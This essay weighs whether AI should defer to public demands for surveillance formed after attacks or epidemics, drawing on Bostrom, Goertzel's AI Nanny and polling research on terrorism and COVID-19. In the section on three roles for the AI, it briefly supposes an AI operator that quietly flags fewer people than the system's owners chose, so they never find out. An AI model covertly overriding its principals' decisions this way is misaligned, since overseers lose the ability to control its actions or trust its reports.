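# Should AI defer to preferences formed under fear, trauma or deprivation?

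## The question and a case to test it on

After a terrorist attack, an epidemic or another disaster, many people come to support surveillance and restrictions that they would have refused before. Governments then have to decide how far to act on that demand. The decision raises an older problem in moral philosophy, which is how much weight a preference deserves when danger or hardship has shaped it. AI makes the problem more pressing because it can read the messages and follow the movements of a whole population, which no police force ever had the staff to do, and because AI systems may advise on the decision, carry it out or even make it. The question is how much weight an AI should give to people's wish for AI to watch others, predict what they will do and restrict them, when that wish comes from fear, trauma or deprivation.

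### Bostrom's forecast

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom predicted that after "a few great cities" were destroyed, the public would likely give strong support to jailing a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter, if that would prevent another attack.

The prediction comes from a thought experiment called "easy nukes". A real atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Deterrence would fail, because a few people would use the weapon whatever happened to them. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so, which in a world of eight billion means more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city. No government could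 keep the recipe secret for long or collect all the glass. The remaining option is to watch everybody and catch people as they begin to prepare.

Bostrom illustrates how a state might do this with a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, fitted with cameras and microphones that point in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects. If something looks suspicious, the system relays the feed to a monitoring station, where a human "freedom officer" can question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. If the cost fell to about $140 per person per year, Bostrom estimates, monitoring everyone in the world would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP.

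He also describes a cruder measure for a state without full monitoring, which would lock up anyone with more than a 1 per cent chance of attempting to destroy a city, according to a set of unreliable indicators. That threshold roughly matches his forecast about innocent prisoners. Of the people exactly at the threshold, 99 in 100 would never have tried to destroy one.

Bostrom cites no opinion research for the forecast. He reasons that spectacular warning shots would make the danger very clear, though he adds that attitudes would also depend on a society's traditions and its norms about privacy. The shift in public attitudes could have two quite different explanations. People may have learned that almost anyone can destroy a city and sensibly changed their minds. Bostrom remarks that even those highly suspicious of government surveillance would presumably want much more of it if nothing else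 could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Alternatively, people may be terrified and willing to agree to anything. The difference hardly matters in the world of easy nukes, where the danger is real either way, but it matters a great deal after an ordinary attack. One of Bostrom's footnotes classes the attacks of 11 September 2001 as insignificantly small by the standards of his paper, yet an attack of that size can still terrify a country.

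Bostrom does not recommend the Panopticon, and he chose the Orwellian names on purpose. Cherwell's *Mass surveillance could save us from extinction, claims Professor*, an Oxford student newspaper's report on his April 2019 TED talk, quotes him as saying that the paper "doesn't exactly argue for mass surveillance" and that the idea has "huge downsides and indeed massive risks". The paper offers no judgement on the overall balance of arguments. It warns that such a system could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life, and that even a system on standby would amount to "turnkey totalitarianism".

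Bostrom's remarks on timing bear most directly on the demands of frightened people. A reliable surveillance system takes years to build, so a state that waits for the catastrophe may be too late. He also suggests that a well-intentioned project begun during a calm period might reduce the risk of totalitarianism by pre-empting a worse one that somebody would otherwise start in a crisis. He thus expects public support to peak during a crisis, when he least trusts the people who would build the system.

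### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI in the Panopticon sorts video for human officers. Eight years earlier, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed giving an AI a much larger role. His paper *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011) imagines an AI somewhat more intelligent than people, connected to surveillance systems across the world and in control of a large force of robots. It would hold dangerous technologies in check while humanity worked out how to create far more powerful AI safely. Goertzel chose the metaphor because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. The AI would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

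The AI's built-in goals include "a strong inhibition" against doing anything with a result that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about it in advance. This is a limited rule of deference, because a large enough majority can block an action but nobody can command one.

Goertzel disliked his own idea. He called it odious, compared it with government, which he also finds odious and necessary, and asked readers for a less odious alternative that was still realistic. To the worry that people might notice a fatal flaw shortly after switching the machine on, when they could no longer undo the mistake, his entire reply is "Oops." Anyone who wonders whether to build such a thing at the request of a frightened public should take that reply seriously, because the public could not change its mind afterwards. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the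 Singularity* (2012), nevertheless suggests that people may come to want an AI Nanny as protection against new technologies. (The "Singularity" of the title is the point at which machine intelligence runs far ahead of ours.)

Another objection is technical. The *Nanny AI* entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about AI and rationality, records Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's view that building a safe nanny would require solving most of the problems it was supposed to buy time for. In the more recent *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel instead argues for open, decentralised AI under collective governance and against any single sovereign.

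### What the terms mean

Here, "AI control" means control of people by AI, and "intrusive AI control" means using AI to watch, predict and restrict what people do. People who work on AI safety commonly use "AI control" differently, for methods of keeping AI systems under human control. People also demand restrictions on AI itself, but that is a different kind of demand.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person prefers X to Y. Someone who tells a pollster that they support scanning private messages is comparing it with something, perhaps another attack, but opinion polls seldom record what.

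Deference means acting on what people say they want because they want it, whether or not one agrees. An AI that sets up message scanning because it has calculated that scanning saves lives is not deferring to the people who want scanning, even though it agrees with them.

An adaptive preference is one that has adjusted to bad or restricted circumstances, as when the fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. In more serious cases the cause is deprivation, a lasting lack of things that a decent life needs, such as food, safety, schooling or rights. A shock is a sudden event, such as an attack or an epidemic, that makes many people feel in danger at once. It is debatable whether a preference that follows a shock is adaptive, because the frightened citizen acquires a new wish instead of giving up one he cannot satisfy, as the fox does.

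Autonomy, finally, is governing one's life by motives and values that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) adds that these must not be the product of "manipulative or distorting external forces". Much of the disagreement is about what that phrase covers. Fear can distort judgement, but it is also an ordinary response to danger, and a person who felt no fear after a bombing would not obviously judge better.

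### Three roles for the AI

What deference costs depends on what the AI is doing when it meets the demand.

The AI may be an adviser that drafts a scanning law or sets out the options when a minister, legislator or voter asks for help. It can tell the minister that public support may fade, or that the measure will sweep up innocent people, and the minister remains free to ignore it. In this role, the AI can voice doubts about a preference without overriding anyone.

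An AI may instead operate a system that other people have chosen, as the classifiers in the Panopticon do. Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny* proposes such a system, a global "AI Police" that would predict what potential terrorists will do and stop them. He wants it to run on narrow AI, meaning systems without general intelligence, because a superintelligent nanny would bring back all the problems of control. An operator that doubted the public's demand could quietly flag fewer people. It would then be undoing a decision that others had the authority to make, and they might never find out.

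Or the AI may be a planner like Goertzel's nanny, which picks its own actions in pursuit of its goals. A planner cannot leave the question to someone else, so it needs a rule for whose wishes count and when to consult them. Goertzel gives his nanny an inhibition against actions that a strong majority would oppose, but does not specify whether he means the majority in the week before an attack or the week after.

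### Three possible answers

An AI in any of these roles could defer fully and treat the demand like any other public preference. The case for this is that people in danger are entitled to decide about their own safety, and that an AI which chooses among their wishes takes a power nobody gave it. The first objection is that full deference can harm people who never agreed to it, such as the hundred innocent people in Bostrom's forecast who are jailed for other people's peace of mind.

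The AI could give the demand less weight than it would give the same demand from people who had not been through a shock, and perhaps no weight at all. That protects the prisoners. But somebody has to judge whose fear counts as a distortion, and if the AI does, it will be telling people who have just been attacked that they don't know their own minds.

The remaining option is to defer conditionally, acting on the demand only in a form that limits the damage if the demand proves temporary. One such condition is an expiry clause, which ends a measure on a set date unless it is approved again. Bostrom sketches another, "structured transparency", under which a surveillance system runs only if several independent parties give permission. Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, thinks we should be extremely hesitant to accept anything like the Panopticon, but asks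 whether surveillance could come with guarantees strong enough to leave people at least as free as they are now. Conditions like these limit the damage only if they hold, and Bostrom quotes a warning from 2013 that an architecture of surveillance, once established, would be difficult to dismantle.

### An invented case

The following case and its figures are invented. A country is considering a law under which AI would scan all private messages and the police could detain the people it flags before they commit a crime. Then terrorists attack the capital. Pollsters ask about the law three times.

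| When | Support the law | Do not support it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 40% | 60% |
| One month after | 56% | 44% |
| One year after | 50% | 50% |

If nobody moved the other way, 40 of the 56 supporters in the second poll already wanted the surveillance law before the attack, and the attack added the other 16, or about 29 per cent. Fear of this attack would then explain only part of the demand, so an AI that dismissed all of it as panic would mostly be dismissing people who had not changed their minds.

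The figure of 16 new supporters assumes that no earlier supporter turned against the law. If a few did, more than 16 of the 56 must be new. In the extreme case, all 56 could be new and all of the original 40 could have defected. To find out, pollsters would have to interview the same people again instead of drawing a fresh sample each time. Fear may also have influenced the views of the original 40. Some of them may have lived for years in places where nobody was safe, which would be a form of deprivation.

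In real cases, too, people can mistake existing attitudes for the effects of a shock. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) recounts how Singapore fought the SARS epidemic of 2003. The government put 8,000 people under home quarantine with extensive video monitoring, kept another 4,300 under telephone surveillance, and issued electronic wrist tags to people who broke quarantine. The population complied, and many observers thought the response increased national pride. According to the same account, Singaporeans widely accept state surveillance as a fact of life, so fear of the virus may not explain much of their acceptance of these controls.

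In the invented country, the 16 new supporters still decide the outcome. Assume that everyone who does not support the law opposes it. If the AI ignores the 16, the law loses by 40 to 44. "Discounting" their views could mean either of two procedures. The AI could give each new supporter less than a full vote. A quarter of a vote each produces a tie, so the law loses only if the AI removes more than three quarters of their weight. Alternatively, the AI could split each new supporter's vote between their present view and the one they held before the attack. The tie then comes when the present view gets five eighths of the vote, so a much milder discount is enough to defeat the law.

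Goertzel's inhibition gives a different result again. Suppose that a "strong majority" means at least 60 per cent. Before the attack 60 per cent oppose the law, so the planner may not impose it. A month later only 44 per cent do, and the inhibition no longer applies. After a year opposition has regained 6 of the 16 points it lost, but at 50 per cent it is still too low to restore the inhibition, so a planner that consulted only current opinion could go on scanning.

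## How much support for surveillance changes after an attack

In the invented country, support for scanning private messages rose from 40 to 56 per cent within a month of the attack. That would be a large rise after a real attack, but not unheard of. Political scientists have published hundreds of studies of how terrorism affects public opinion, most of them since 2001. The average effect they find would raise support for the invented law by about 6 points, and it would still lose. The effect varies widely between attacks, and researchers disagree about how soon it appears and how long it lasts.

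### An attack in the middle of a survey

A poll taken after an attack cannot show on its own how much the attack changed people's views. Comparing frightened people with calm ones doesn't help much, because people who worry about terrorism may have favoured tough policing all along. Experiments that show volunteers a news report about a bombing measure the effect of the report rather than the effect of a real attack.

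The best studies are natural experiments, in which a terrorist attack happens to occur while a large survey is under way. These surveys take weeks or months, so researchers can compare people interviewed before the attack with people interviewed after it. Neither the terrorists nor the respondents chose who would be in which group, so the two groups should be alike except that one has lived through the attack.

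The design works only if the later group has heard about the attack, nothing else that moves opinion happens in the same days, and the attack leaves the mix of respondents unchanged. If frightened people stop opening the door to interviewers, for example, the later group will look calmer than the country is. Researchers check for this by comparing the age, education and past votes of the two groups, and by looking at opinions that terrorism should not affect, such as views on taxes. Because other events interfere more as time passes, the design is most reliable in the first few days after an attack and less useful for learning what the public will think in a year.

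Most of these surveys also question each person only once, so, like the polls in the invented country, they show only the net change.

### The size of the average shift

Godefroidt's meta-analysis, *How Terrorism Does (and Does Not) Affect Citizens’ Political Attitudes*, combined 326 studies from 1985 to 2020, with more than 400,000 respondents in about 30 countries. It converted each result to a correlation, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and then averaged them. Terrorism was correlated with hostility to outsiders (0.126), conservative attitudes (0.131) and loyalty to the nation and its leaders (0.090). Among the conservative attitudes, support for stricter security at the expense of civil liberties had one of the strongest correlations, at 0.164.

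Some of that link is probably not an effect of terrorism. Almost half of the studies surveyed people only once, typically comparing their worries about terrorism with their politics, so they cannot show which came first. Godefroidt found a correlation with conservative attitudes of 0.158 in studies of perceived threat, but only 0.072 in studies of exposure to a specific act of violence, whether through a real attack or a news report in an experiment.

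Much of the other research uses the effect size d, the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. (A standard deviation describes how widely people's answers spread around their average.) For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.158 corresponds to a d of about 0.32, and 0.072 to about 0.14, so the choice of method can more than halve the apparent effect.

The evidence also covers a narrow set of places and attackers. Only seven of the 326 studies took place outside the West and Israel, and about 2 per cent of the estimates concern far-right violence. The averages may not hold for India or Brazil.

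Researchers have since added newer work to Godefroidt's dataset and narrowed it to Islamist terrorism in Western democracies. The resulting 837 estimates, from 170 studies, show an average effect of d = 0.22. But scholars have studied 11 September and a few other shocking attacks far more than the rest, so this average gives more weight to the attacks with the largest effects. Grouping the estimates by attack, for 15 attacks between 2001 and 2018, lowers the average to d = 0.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.09 to 0.23), which is a better guide to the effect the next attack might have.

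It is still only a rough guide, because the estimated effect varies between attacks. It is above 0.20 for the attacks of 11 September, the Paris attacks of November 2015 and the 2007 plot against Fort Dix, an American army base. It is between about 0.05 and 0.10 for the Manchester Arena bombing of 2017 and the murder of the Dutch film-maker Theo van Gogh in 2004. For nearly half of the 15, including the London bombings of 2005, the Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 and the Berlin lorry attack of 2016, the interval includes zero, so the attack may have had no effect. The number of deaths explains less of this variation than one might expect. For example, nobody died at Fort Dix, because the authorities stopped the plot.

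Published averages can be too high because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Egger's regression tests for this bias by checking whether small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, as they would if small studies with null results went unpublished. Trim-and-fill estimates how many weak results are missing and adds them back. Godefroidt found little evidence of this bias except in studies of loyalty to the nation and its leaders. The extended dataset shows some bias, though probably too little to overturn its main finding that reactions have neither weakened nor strengthened over the years. The true average may still be somewhat below 0.16.

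### Do people get used to attacks?

Several commentators and scholars have suggested that Western publics have grown numb to terrorism, but the research gives an AI or a government little reason to expect each new attack to produce a weaker demand for surveillance than the last. Reported effects shrank by about 0.01 standard deviations a year after 2001, but American studies, which find larger effects than others, also fell from 63 per cent of the research before 2005 to 22 per cent afterwards. Once the analysis accounts for the country, the number of deaths and the study design, the yearly decline is only 0.003, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The number of earlier attacks also makes little difference.

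Two attacks at London Bridge allow a closer comparison. In June 2017 three men drove a van into pedestrians and stabbed people in a nearby market, and in November 2019 a lone attacker stabbed several people in the same area. Both attacks came during general election campaigns, when tens of thousands of people were using the website WhoGetsMyVoteUK to compare their opinions with the parties' policies, so the site recorded thousands of answers in the few days before and after each attack.

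| Attitude | Shift after the 2017 attack (d) | Shift after the 2019 attack (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Support for tougher security policies | 0.15 to 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.13 |
| Support for restricting immigration | 0.08 to 0.11 | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Feeling English | 0.07 to 0.10 | 0.07 to 0.09 |

These changes appeared within three days. The security questions covered proposals such as letting the security services monitor people's internet use, but they were worded differently in the two years, so the slightly smaller shift in 2019 is weak evidence of a smaller effect. Views on economic redistribution and the environment did not change, which suggests that the attacks, rather than the campaigns, changed the other answers. The effects were still visible on election day, up to two weeks later.

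These may be the most useful numbers in the literature for the question of surveillance, because they measure roughly the right attitude, with a sound design and large samples. The site's users were younger, better educated and more interested in politics than the average voter, but weighting their answers to match the census changed the results little.

### From effect sizes to votes

How many people change sides when opinion shifts by 0.16 standard deviations depends on how attitudes are spread across the public. If attitudes follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and everyone above a fixed point on the scale supports the surveillance law, then 40 per cent support puts that point about 0.25 standard deviations above the average person. An attack that moves everyone up by 0.16 reduces the gap to 0.09 and raises support to about 46 per cent. A shift of 0.4 moves the average person past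 the point and raises support to about 56 per cent.

| Support before the attack | After a shift of d = 0.16 | After a shift of d = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 19% |
| 25% | 30% | 39% |
| 40% | 46% | 56% |
| 50% | 56% | 66% |

The same shift in attitudes changes more people's positions when opinion is evenly divided, because more people are close to switching sides. An average attack can therefore create a majority for a measure that nearly half the public already supports, but an unpopular measure stays unpopular even after a large shock.

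The table is only an illustration, because the pooled figure of 0.16 combines several attitudes. In the extended dataset, 42 per cent of the estimates concern outsiders such as Muslims and immigrants, 36 per cent concern security policy and other conservative views, and the rest concern loyalty to the nation and its leaders. The calculation also assumes that everyone's views shift by the same amount, which did not happen in London in 2005.

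### London, July 2005

On 7 July 2005 four suicide bombers killed 52 people on London's trains and buses. Interviews for that year's British Social Attitudes Survey ran from the end of May to late November, and included questions about phone tapping, compulsory identity cards, arbitrary detention and the torture of suspects. *Wait and see?* (Epifanio, Giani and Ivandic, 2021) uses the interview dates to track opinion from week to week.

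Fear rose in the first week after the bombings, when people rated another attack as much more likely than people had before. Support for restricting privacy or suspects' rights showed no statistically significant change that week, but over the next three weeks it rose to about 0.4 standard deviations above its earlier level. From August to November, support for restricting privacy was just as high, while support for restricting suspects' rights fell slightly. Epifanio and colleagues conclude that the public takes a "wait-and-see" attitude and does not demand harsh laws in a panic.

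The lack of a detectable change in the first week is the weakest part of this finding, because it rests on only about 240 people. The estimates for that week were positive on every measure but too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The later rise on the privacy index was 0.59 points, or roughly 0.4 standard deviations according to the paper. By the same conversion, the first-week estimate of 0.24 points is about 0.16 standard deviations, the same as the average effect of an attack in the pooled research. Support for tapping phones and email, the measure closest to surveillance, came nearest to a detectable rise. Epifanio and colleagues dismiss that as a probable false positive, and with eight measures it may well be one. But the London Bridge surveys, with thousands of respondents, found a shift within three days, so it would be rash to conclude that the public does not react in the first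 week.

The evidence for the later rise is stronger, because the difference between the first week and the following three was statistically significant. But 0.4 is high even for the London bombings. The pooled estimate for that attack, across several studies and several kinds of attitude, is d = 0.13, and its interval includes zero.

Carlos Bozzoli and Cathérine Müller had already analysed the same survey in 2011. Epifanio and colleagues explain that the pair wanted to know how the perceived risk of an attack affects the demand for security, and used the bombings as a statistical instrument because they raised perceived risk for reasons unrelated to people's politics. If people then wanted more security, the higher perceived risk was plausibly the cause. The method assumes that the bombings affected what people wanted only by changing perceived risk, and it would give the wrong answer if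 angry headlines changed minds directly. The timing in London raises some doubt about this assumption, because perceived risk jumped in the first week but most of the rise in support for restrictions came later. Something besides perceived risk may have contributed to that rise.

### Where the demand came from

Epifanio and colleagues suspect that newspaper coverage changed people's views. In the first week, the press mostly described what had happened, with words such as "train", "bus" and "tube". Over the next three weeks, the articles turned to the police, the government and new terror laws, and the number of tabloid articles about terrorism peaked. Support for restricting privacy rose only among people without a university degree. Labour voters did not change their views on either privacy or suspects' rights. British tabloids have a largely working-class readership and most lean to the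 right, so the people who changed their minds were roughly those one would expect to read them.

Politicians seem to have had less effect on opinion. On 5 August the Labour prime minister, Tony Blair, announced twelve counter-terrorism measures and warned that the rules of the game were changing. Support for restrictions did not rise afterwards. If voters had been following the government, Labour supporters would probably have shifted most. This is a weak test, though, because opinion had already shifted before Blair spoke.

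The evidence that newspapers shifted opinion is also circumstantial, and Epifanio and colleagues call it descriptive. They could not link individual readers to what they had read, because only thirteen of the people interviewed in the first week read the *Sun* and only three read the *Guardian*. Editors may have been following their readers' opinions. People may also have needed a few weeks to think, or to take in the news that the bombers were British citizens. A second group of terrorists tried and failed to bomb London on 21 July, but opinion was no different in the week after than in the week before.

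If newspapers did produce much of the demand, an AI that deferred to it would be deferring partly to newspaper editors. The demand may still deserve weight, because people learn most of what they know about public affairs from the media, and some of what they learned in July 2005 was true and relevant. But it would also depend on which measures somebody had presented to the public. Clem Brooks and Jeff Manza found something similar in American survey experiments, which Epifanio and colleagues also describe. Respondents were more willing to support harsh counter-terrorism measures when a slight change of wording made foreigners the target, and support grew once a measure was in place.

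### How long fear lasts

Bove, Efthyvoulou and Pickard (2023), in *Are the Effects of Terrorism Short-Lived?*, tracked fear of terrorism for longer and with more data, using monthly internet surveys of about 1,300 British voters. They looked at three deadly attacks: the London bombings, the attack on Glasgow airport in 2007 and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in 2013. Before the attacks, about 52 per cent of respondents thought the risk of terrorism was getting worse. The figure was above 75 per cent in the first few days afterwards and still clearly above its old level 120 days later.

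Most of that persistence came from the London bombings. After Glasgow and the Rigby murder, perceived risk jumped by about as much in the first week, but it fell within a month and then returned to normal or close to it. Bove and colleagues also examined three foiled attacks on aircraft. These raised perceived risk by about 40 per cent less in the first week, and the effect soon disappeared. The surveys show how long people stay worried, but not how long they go on wanting surveillance, because they did not measure support for restrictions.

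The strongest evidence against lasting effects comes from *The effect of terrorist attacks on attitudes and its duration* (Turkoglu and Chadefaux, 2022). It uses surveys from 30 European democracies between 2002 and 2017 to compare attitudes after successful attacks with attitudes after failed ones, such as when a bomb did not go off. Terrorists choose their targets but not whether an attack fails, so this comparison removes a bias that affects simpler studies. On the day after a successful attack, life satisfaction was about a quarter of a point lower on a scale from 0 to 10. All such effects disappeared within two weeks, and opinions of the government and of immigrants never changed.

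Part of the conflict arises because Turkoglu and Chadefaux compared successful attacks with failed ones. Failed attacks frighten people too, as Bove and colleagues found with the aircraft plots, so the comparison subtracts whatever effect the two have in common and understates what an attack does to a country that was previously calm. Turkoglu and Chadefaux also averaged over many small attacks of the kind whose effects fade quickly in the British data, and none of their questions were about surveillance. Their result is good evidence that a typical attack has little effect on general political attitudes. It is weaker evidence about the rare attack that kills dozens of people in a capital city, which is the kind most likely to produce a surveillance law.

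### The long run in America

The natural experiments cover only the first few months after an attack. Evidence for longer periods comes only from repeated polls, which have no comparison group. Since 2011, AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC, has asked Americans whether fighting terrorism sometimes requires the government to give up some of people's rights and freedoms, as Kinnard and Swanson explain in *Americans less positive about civil liberties* (2021). In 2011, 64 per cent agreed. AP-NORC's *Civil liberties and security* (2021) reports that the figure had fallen to 54 per cent by 2015 and was the same in 2021. By 2023 it was 48 per cent, according to PBS's *Democrats and Republicans are skeptical of U.S. espionage, says AP-NORC poll*.

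This looks like a shock slowly wearing off, although the series begins ten years after the attacks of 11 September and so doesn't cover the original rise or the first decade of any decline. Epifanio and colleagues cite earlier evidence of a decline from the political scientist Darren Davis, who found less support for such measures in 2003 and 2004 than in 2001.

Party politics may better explain the later decline. The share of Republicans who said sacrificing some rights was sometimes necessary fell from 69 per cent in 2011 to 62 per cent in 2015 and 46 per cent in 2021. Among Democrats it was 64 per cent in 2021, about the same as in earlier polls. If fading memory of the attacks were the only cause, support should have fallen in both parties. Republicans may instead have come to distrust the government that would hold the powers. Support among Democrats did fall later, to 55 per cent in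 AP-NORC's *The public is divided on whether sacrificing some rights is needed* (2023).

The 2015 poll took place in December, a month after the Paris attacks and days after a mass shooting by Islamist extremists in San Bernardino, California. AP-NORC found that the share of Americans with a great deal of concern that they or a relative might become a victim of an attack had doubled since 2013, from 10 to 20 per cent. Yet willingness to sacrifice freedoms was 10 points lower than in 2011. The attacks may have raised it from an even lower level, but there is no poll from early November to compare. At least over several years, willingness to give up freedoms does not simply rise and fall with fear.

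Support for particular powers also depends on when and how pollsters ask. In the same December poll, 56 per cent favoured warrantless surveillance of internet communications, including those of US citizens, and 28 per cent opposed it, the Associated Press reported. By 2023 fewer than a third supported warrantless monitoring of internet searches, or of phone calls and emails outside the country, and even fewer supported monitoring communications inside it. The Standard's *25 years after 911 Americans fear domestic extremists more than foreign attacks* reports that 65 per cent in an August 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll opposed letting intelligence agencies monitor citizens' electronic communications without a warrant. Different pollsters asked different questions, so the exact size of the fall is uncertain.

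Americans still support some of the measures that followed the 2001 attacks. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 71 per cent of Democrats and 75 per cent of Republicans thought tighter airport security had been worth the disruption. Fear of terrorism has lasted too, as Gallup found in 2026 that the share of Americans worried about becoming a victim was only slightly below its historical average of 41 per cent.

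### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have measured support for AI surveillance or facial recognition before and after any recent attack. Pollsters did question Australians after gunmen killed 15 people at a Hanukkah celebration at Bondi Beach in Sydney in December 2025. About seven in ten supported tougher penalties for hate speech and extremist groups, according to The Indian Sun's *The Age poll backs tougher extremism laws & visa checks* (2025), and a majority wanted stricter screening of visa applicants for extremist views. YouGov's *Australians overwhelmingly support stronger gun laws following Bondi attack* reports that only 8 per cent wanted to leave the gun laws unchanged. These results suggest that a frightened public may ask for many things besides surveillance.

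An older Australian survey is more relevant because researchers questioned about 600 people after a gunman took hostages in Sydney's Lindt Café in December 2014. More than half found facial recognition and internet monitoring acceptable, according to Biometric Update's *University study shows Australians willing to sacrifice privacy for security*. A single figure from after the siege cannot show how much of that acceptance the siege caused.

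Support for surveillance may not change much after an attack, because facial recognition can be popular for reasons unrelated to terrorism. In Britain, 64 per cent support government plans for 40 new vans that scan faces in town centres and high-crime areas to find wanted criminals, and 17 per cent oppose them, according to Ipsos' *Public back the use of facial recognition for safer streets*. McDonald (2026), in *Three in five Britons fear being wrongly caught*, describes an Opinium poll in which almost 60 per cent of Britons saw live facial recognition as a step towards a surveillance state, so some people may want the vans and still worry about where they will lead.

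Americans' support for surveillance depends heavily on who is being watched. YouGov's *Privacy and Government Surveillance* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 34 per cent would sacrifice more privacy for less crime and terrorism and 38 per cent would not. Only 6 per cent said monitoring a citizen's private social media messages was always acceptable, while 55 per cent would accept it only when the person is under investigation for a crime. For public facial recognition, the figures were 9 and 52 per cent.

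The invented law would scan everyone's messages, so the 6 per cent figure is the closer match. Under the bell-curve assumption, an average attack would raise support from 6 to about 8 per cent, and a shift as large as the one in London in 2005 would raise it to only about 12 per cent. If a government described its law as a trade of privacy for safety, support would start at 34 per cent, and the same large shift would raise it to almost half.

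## Whether a crisis changes beliefs or values

Polls can show how many people come to support surveillance after a shock, but seldom why. In the invented country, 16 percent of people changed their minds about scanning private messages. They may have decided another attack was more likely than they had thought, or come to care less about privacy. An AI deciding how far to defer to them needs to know which, because accurate information can undo a mistaken belief about danger but not a change in values.

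### Risk and threshold

Alsan, Braghieri and colleagues (2023), in *Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis*, use a simple model of how people decide whether to give up a liberty. Each person has a risk belief, R, about how likely or how bad the danger is, and a threshold, c, for each liberty. They are willing to give up a liberty when R is greater than c. Thresholds differ between liberties, so the same person may accept a curfew but refuse to let the government read her messages. Support for a measure is the share of people whose R is above their c. A crisis can increase that share by raising R, lowering c, or both.

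Suppose a woman would accept message scanning only if the chance of an attack in the next year were above 10 per cent. She thinks the chance is 5 per cent, so she says no. After an attack, she thinks it is 15 per cent and says yes, with the same values as before. If good evidence then persuades her that the true figure is 6 per cent, she will say no again. But if the attack also lowered her threshold to 4 per cent, that evidence will not change her answer, because 6 is still more than 4. She would accept scanning even at the 5 per cent risk she believed in before the attack.

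| | Risk belief (R) | Threshold (c) | Accepts scanning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 5% | 10% | No |
| After it, if only her belief changes | 15% | 10% | Yes |
| The same, once she learns the true risk | 6% | 10% | No |
| After it, if her threshold falls too | 15% | 4% | Yes |
| The same, once she learns the true risk | 6% | 4% | Yes |

If only her belief has changed, an AI adviser that knows the true risk should tell her. Acting on her demand without telling her would give her a law she would reject by her own standards. If her threshold has fallen because she now cares less about privacy, she is not making a factual mistake. An AI that still refused to act on her wish would need a reason to prefer her old values to her new ones, which is much harder to find.

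A change of belief does not always need correcting, either. If the true risk is 15 per cent, she was wrong when she was calm and learned something from the attack.

Mistaken beliefs among a small share of voters could decide the vote in the invented country. A month after the attack, 56 of every 100 voters there supported the law, including 16 new supporters. If 7 of those 16 supported it only because they overestimated the danger, correcting their mistake would cut support to 49 per cent and the law would lose.

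R is a belief, but the threshold c depends on both beliefs and values. Suppose the woman thinks scanning would stop 40 per cent of attacks, and regards losing the privacy of her messages as 4 per cent as bad as an attack. Scanning is then worth it to her when R × 0.4 is greater than 0.04, or when R is above 10 per cent. If a minister convinces her that scanning would stop every attack, her threshold falls to 4 per cent, although she values her privacy as much as before. An AI would have to check her beliefs about both scanning and terrorists before concluding that her values had changed.

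### The pandemic surveys

Alsan and colleagues collected about 550,000 survey responses in 15 countries between March 2020 and January 2021. Most came from a weekly survey in 13 countries. A longer survey of about 13,000 people in seven countries, including China and South Korea, ran for three weeks in spring 2020. Respondents rated from 0 to 10 how far they agreed that they would sacrifice their own rights and freedoms in a crisis like the pandemic to protect the health of society, and the researchers counted any answer above 5 as willing. At the start of the pandemic, 77 per cent were willing on average. The figure was 83 per cent in China, about 61 per cent in the United States and 42 per cent in Japan.

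People who were more worried about health were also more willing to give up rights, but the worry may not have been the cause. Alsan and colleagues tested for a causal effect in two ways. The first used sudden local rises in COVID-19 deaths as a source of worry unrelated to people's politics, much as Bozzoli and Müller had used the London bombings. After controlling for lockdowns, earlier deaths and trends common to all regions, the researchers estimated how much the extra worry changed people's stated willingness to give up rights.

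The second was an experiment in the longer survey. Outside China, a random half of the respondents saw an explanation of how quickly an epidemic grows, how it can overwhelm hospitals and how measures such as social distancing slow it. The table shows the estimated effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in "health insecurity", the researchers' term for worry about people's health and hospital capacity.

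| Willing to | Effect estimated from local deaths | Effect estimated from the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sacrifice own rights | 10.5 points | 16.0 points |
| Relax privacy protections | 12.9 points | 20.3 points |
| Let the government control the media | 17.4 points | 21.1 points |
| Suspend democratic procedures | 22.9 points | 13.8 points |

The experiment also offered participants a link to a contact-tracing app, and about 47 per cent of the control group wanted it. A one-standard-deviation rise in health insecurity increased that share by 22 percentage points. The experimental estimate of the effect on support for suspending democratic procedures is less certain than the others, and its 95 per cent interval just includes zero. Greater worry had no detectable effect on support for closing borders or keeping people at home.

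Together the two methods give good evidence that worry about health makes people more willing to give up liberties, but the size of the effect is less certain. Reading the information raised health insecurity by only 0.13 standard deviations, so its direct effect on willingness to sacrifice rights was about 2 points. The figure of 16 is an extrapolation to a much larger increase in worry than anyone in the experiment went through. A real epidemic may well frighten people that much more than a few screens of text and pictures did.

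The weekly survey has an advantage over most of the research on terrorism because about 83,000 people answered it more than once. Alsan and colleagues compared each person's answers over time and found an effect on willingness to sacrifice rights similar to their main estimate, so individuals were changing their minds as deaths rose and fell.

### Why the surveys cannot separate R from c

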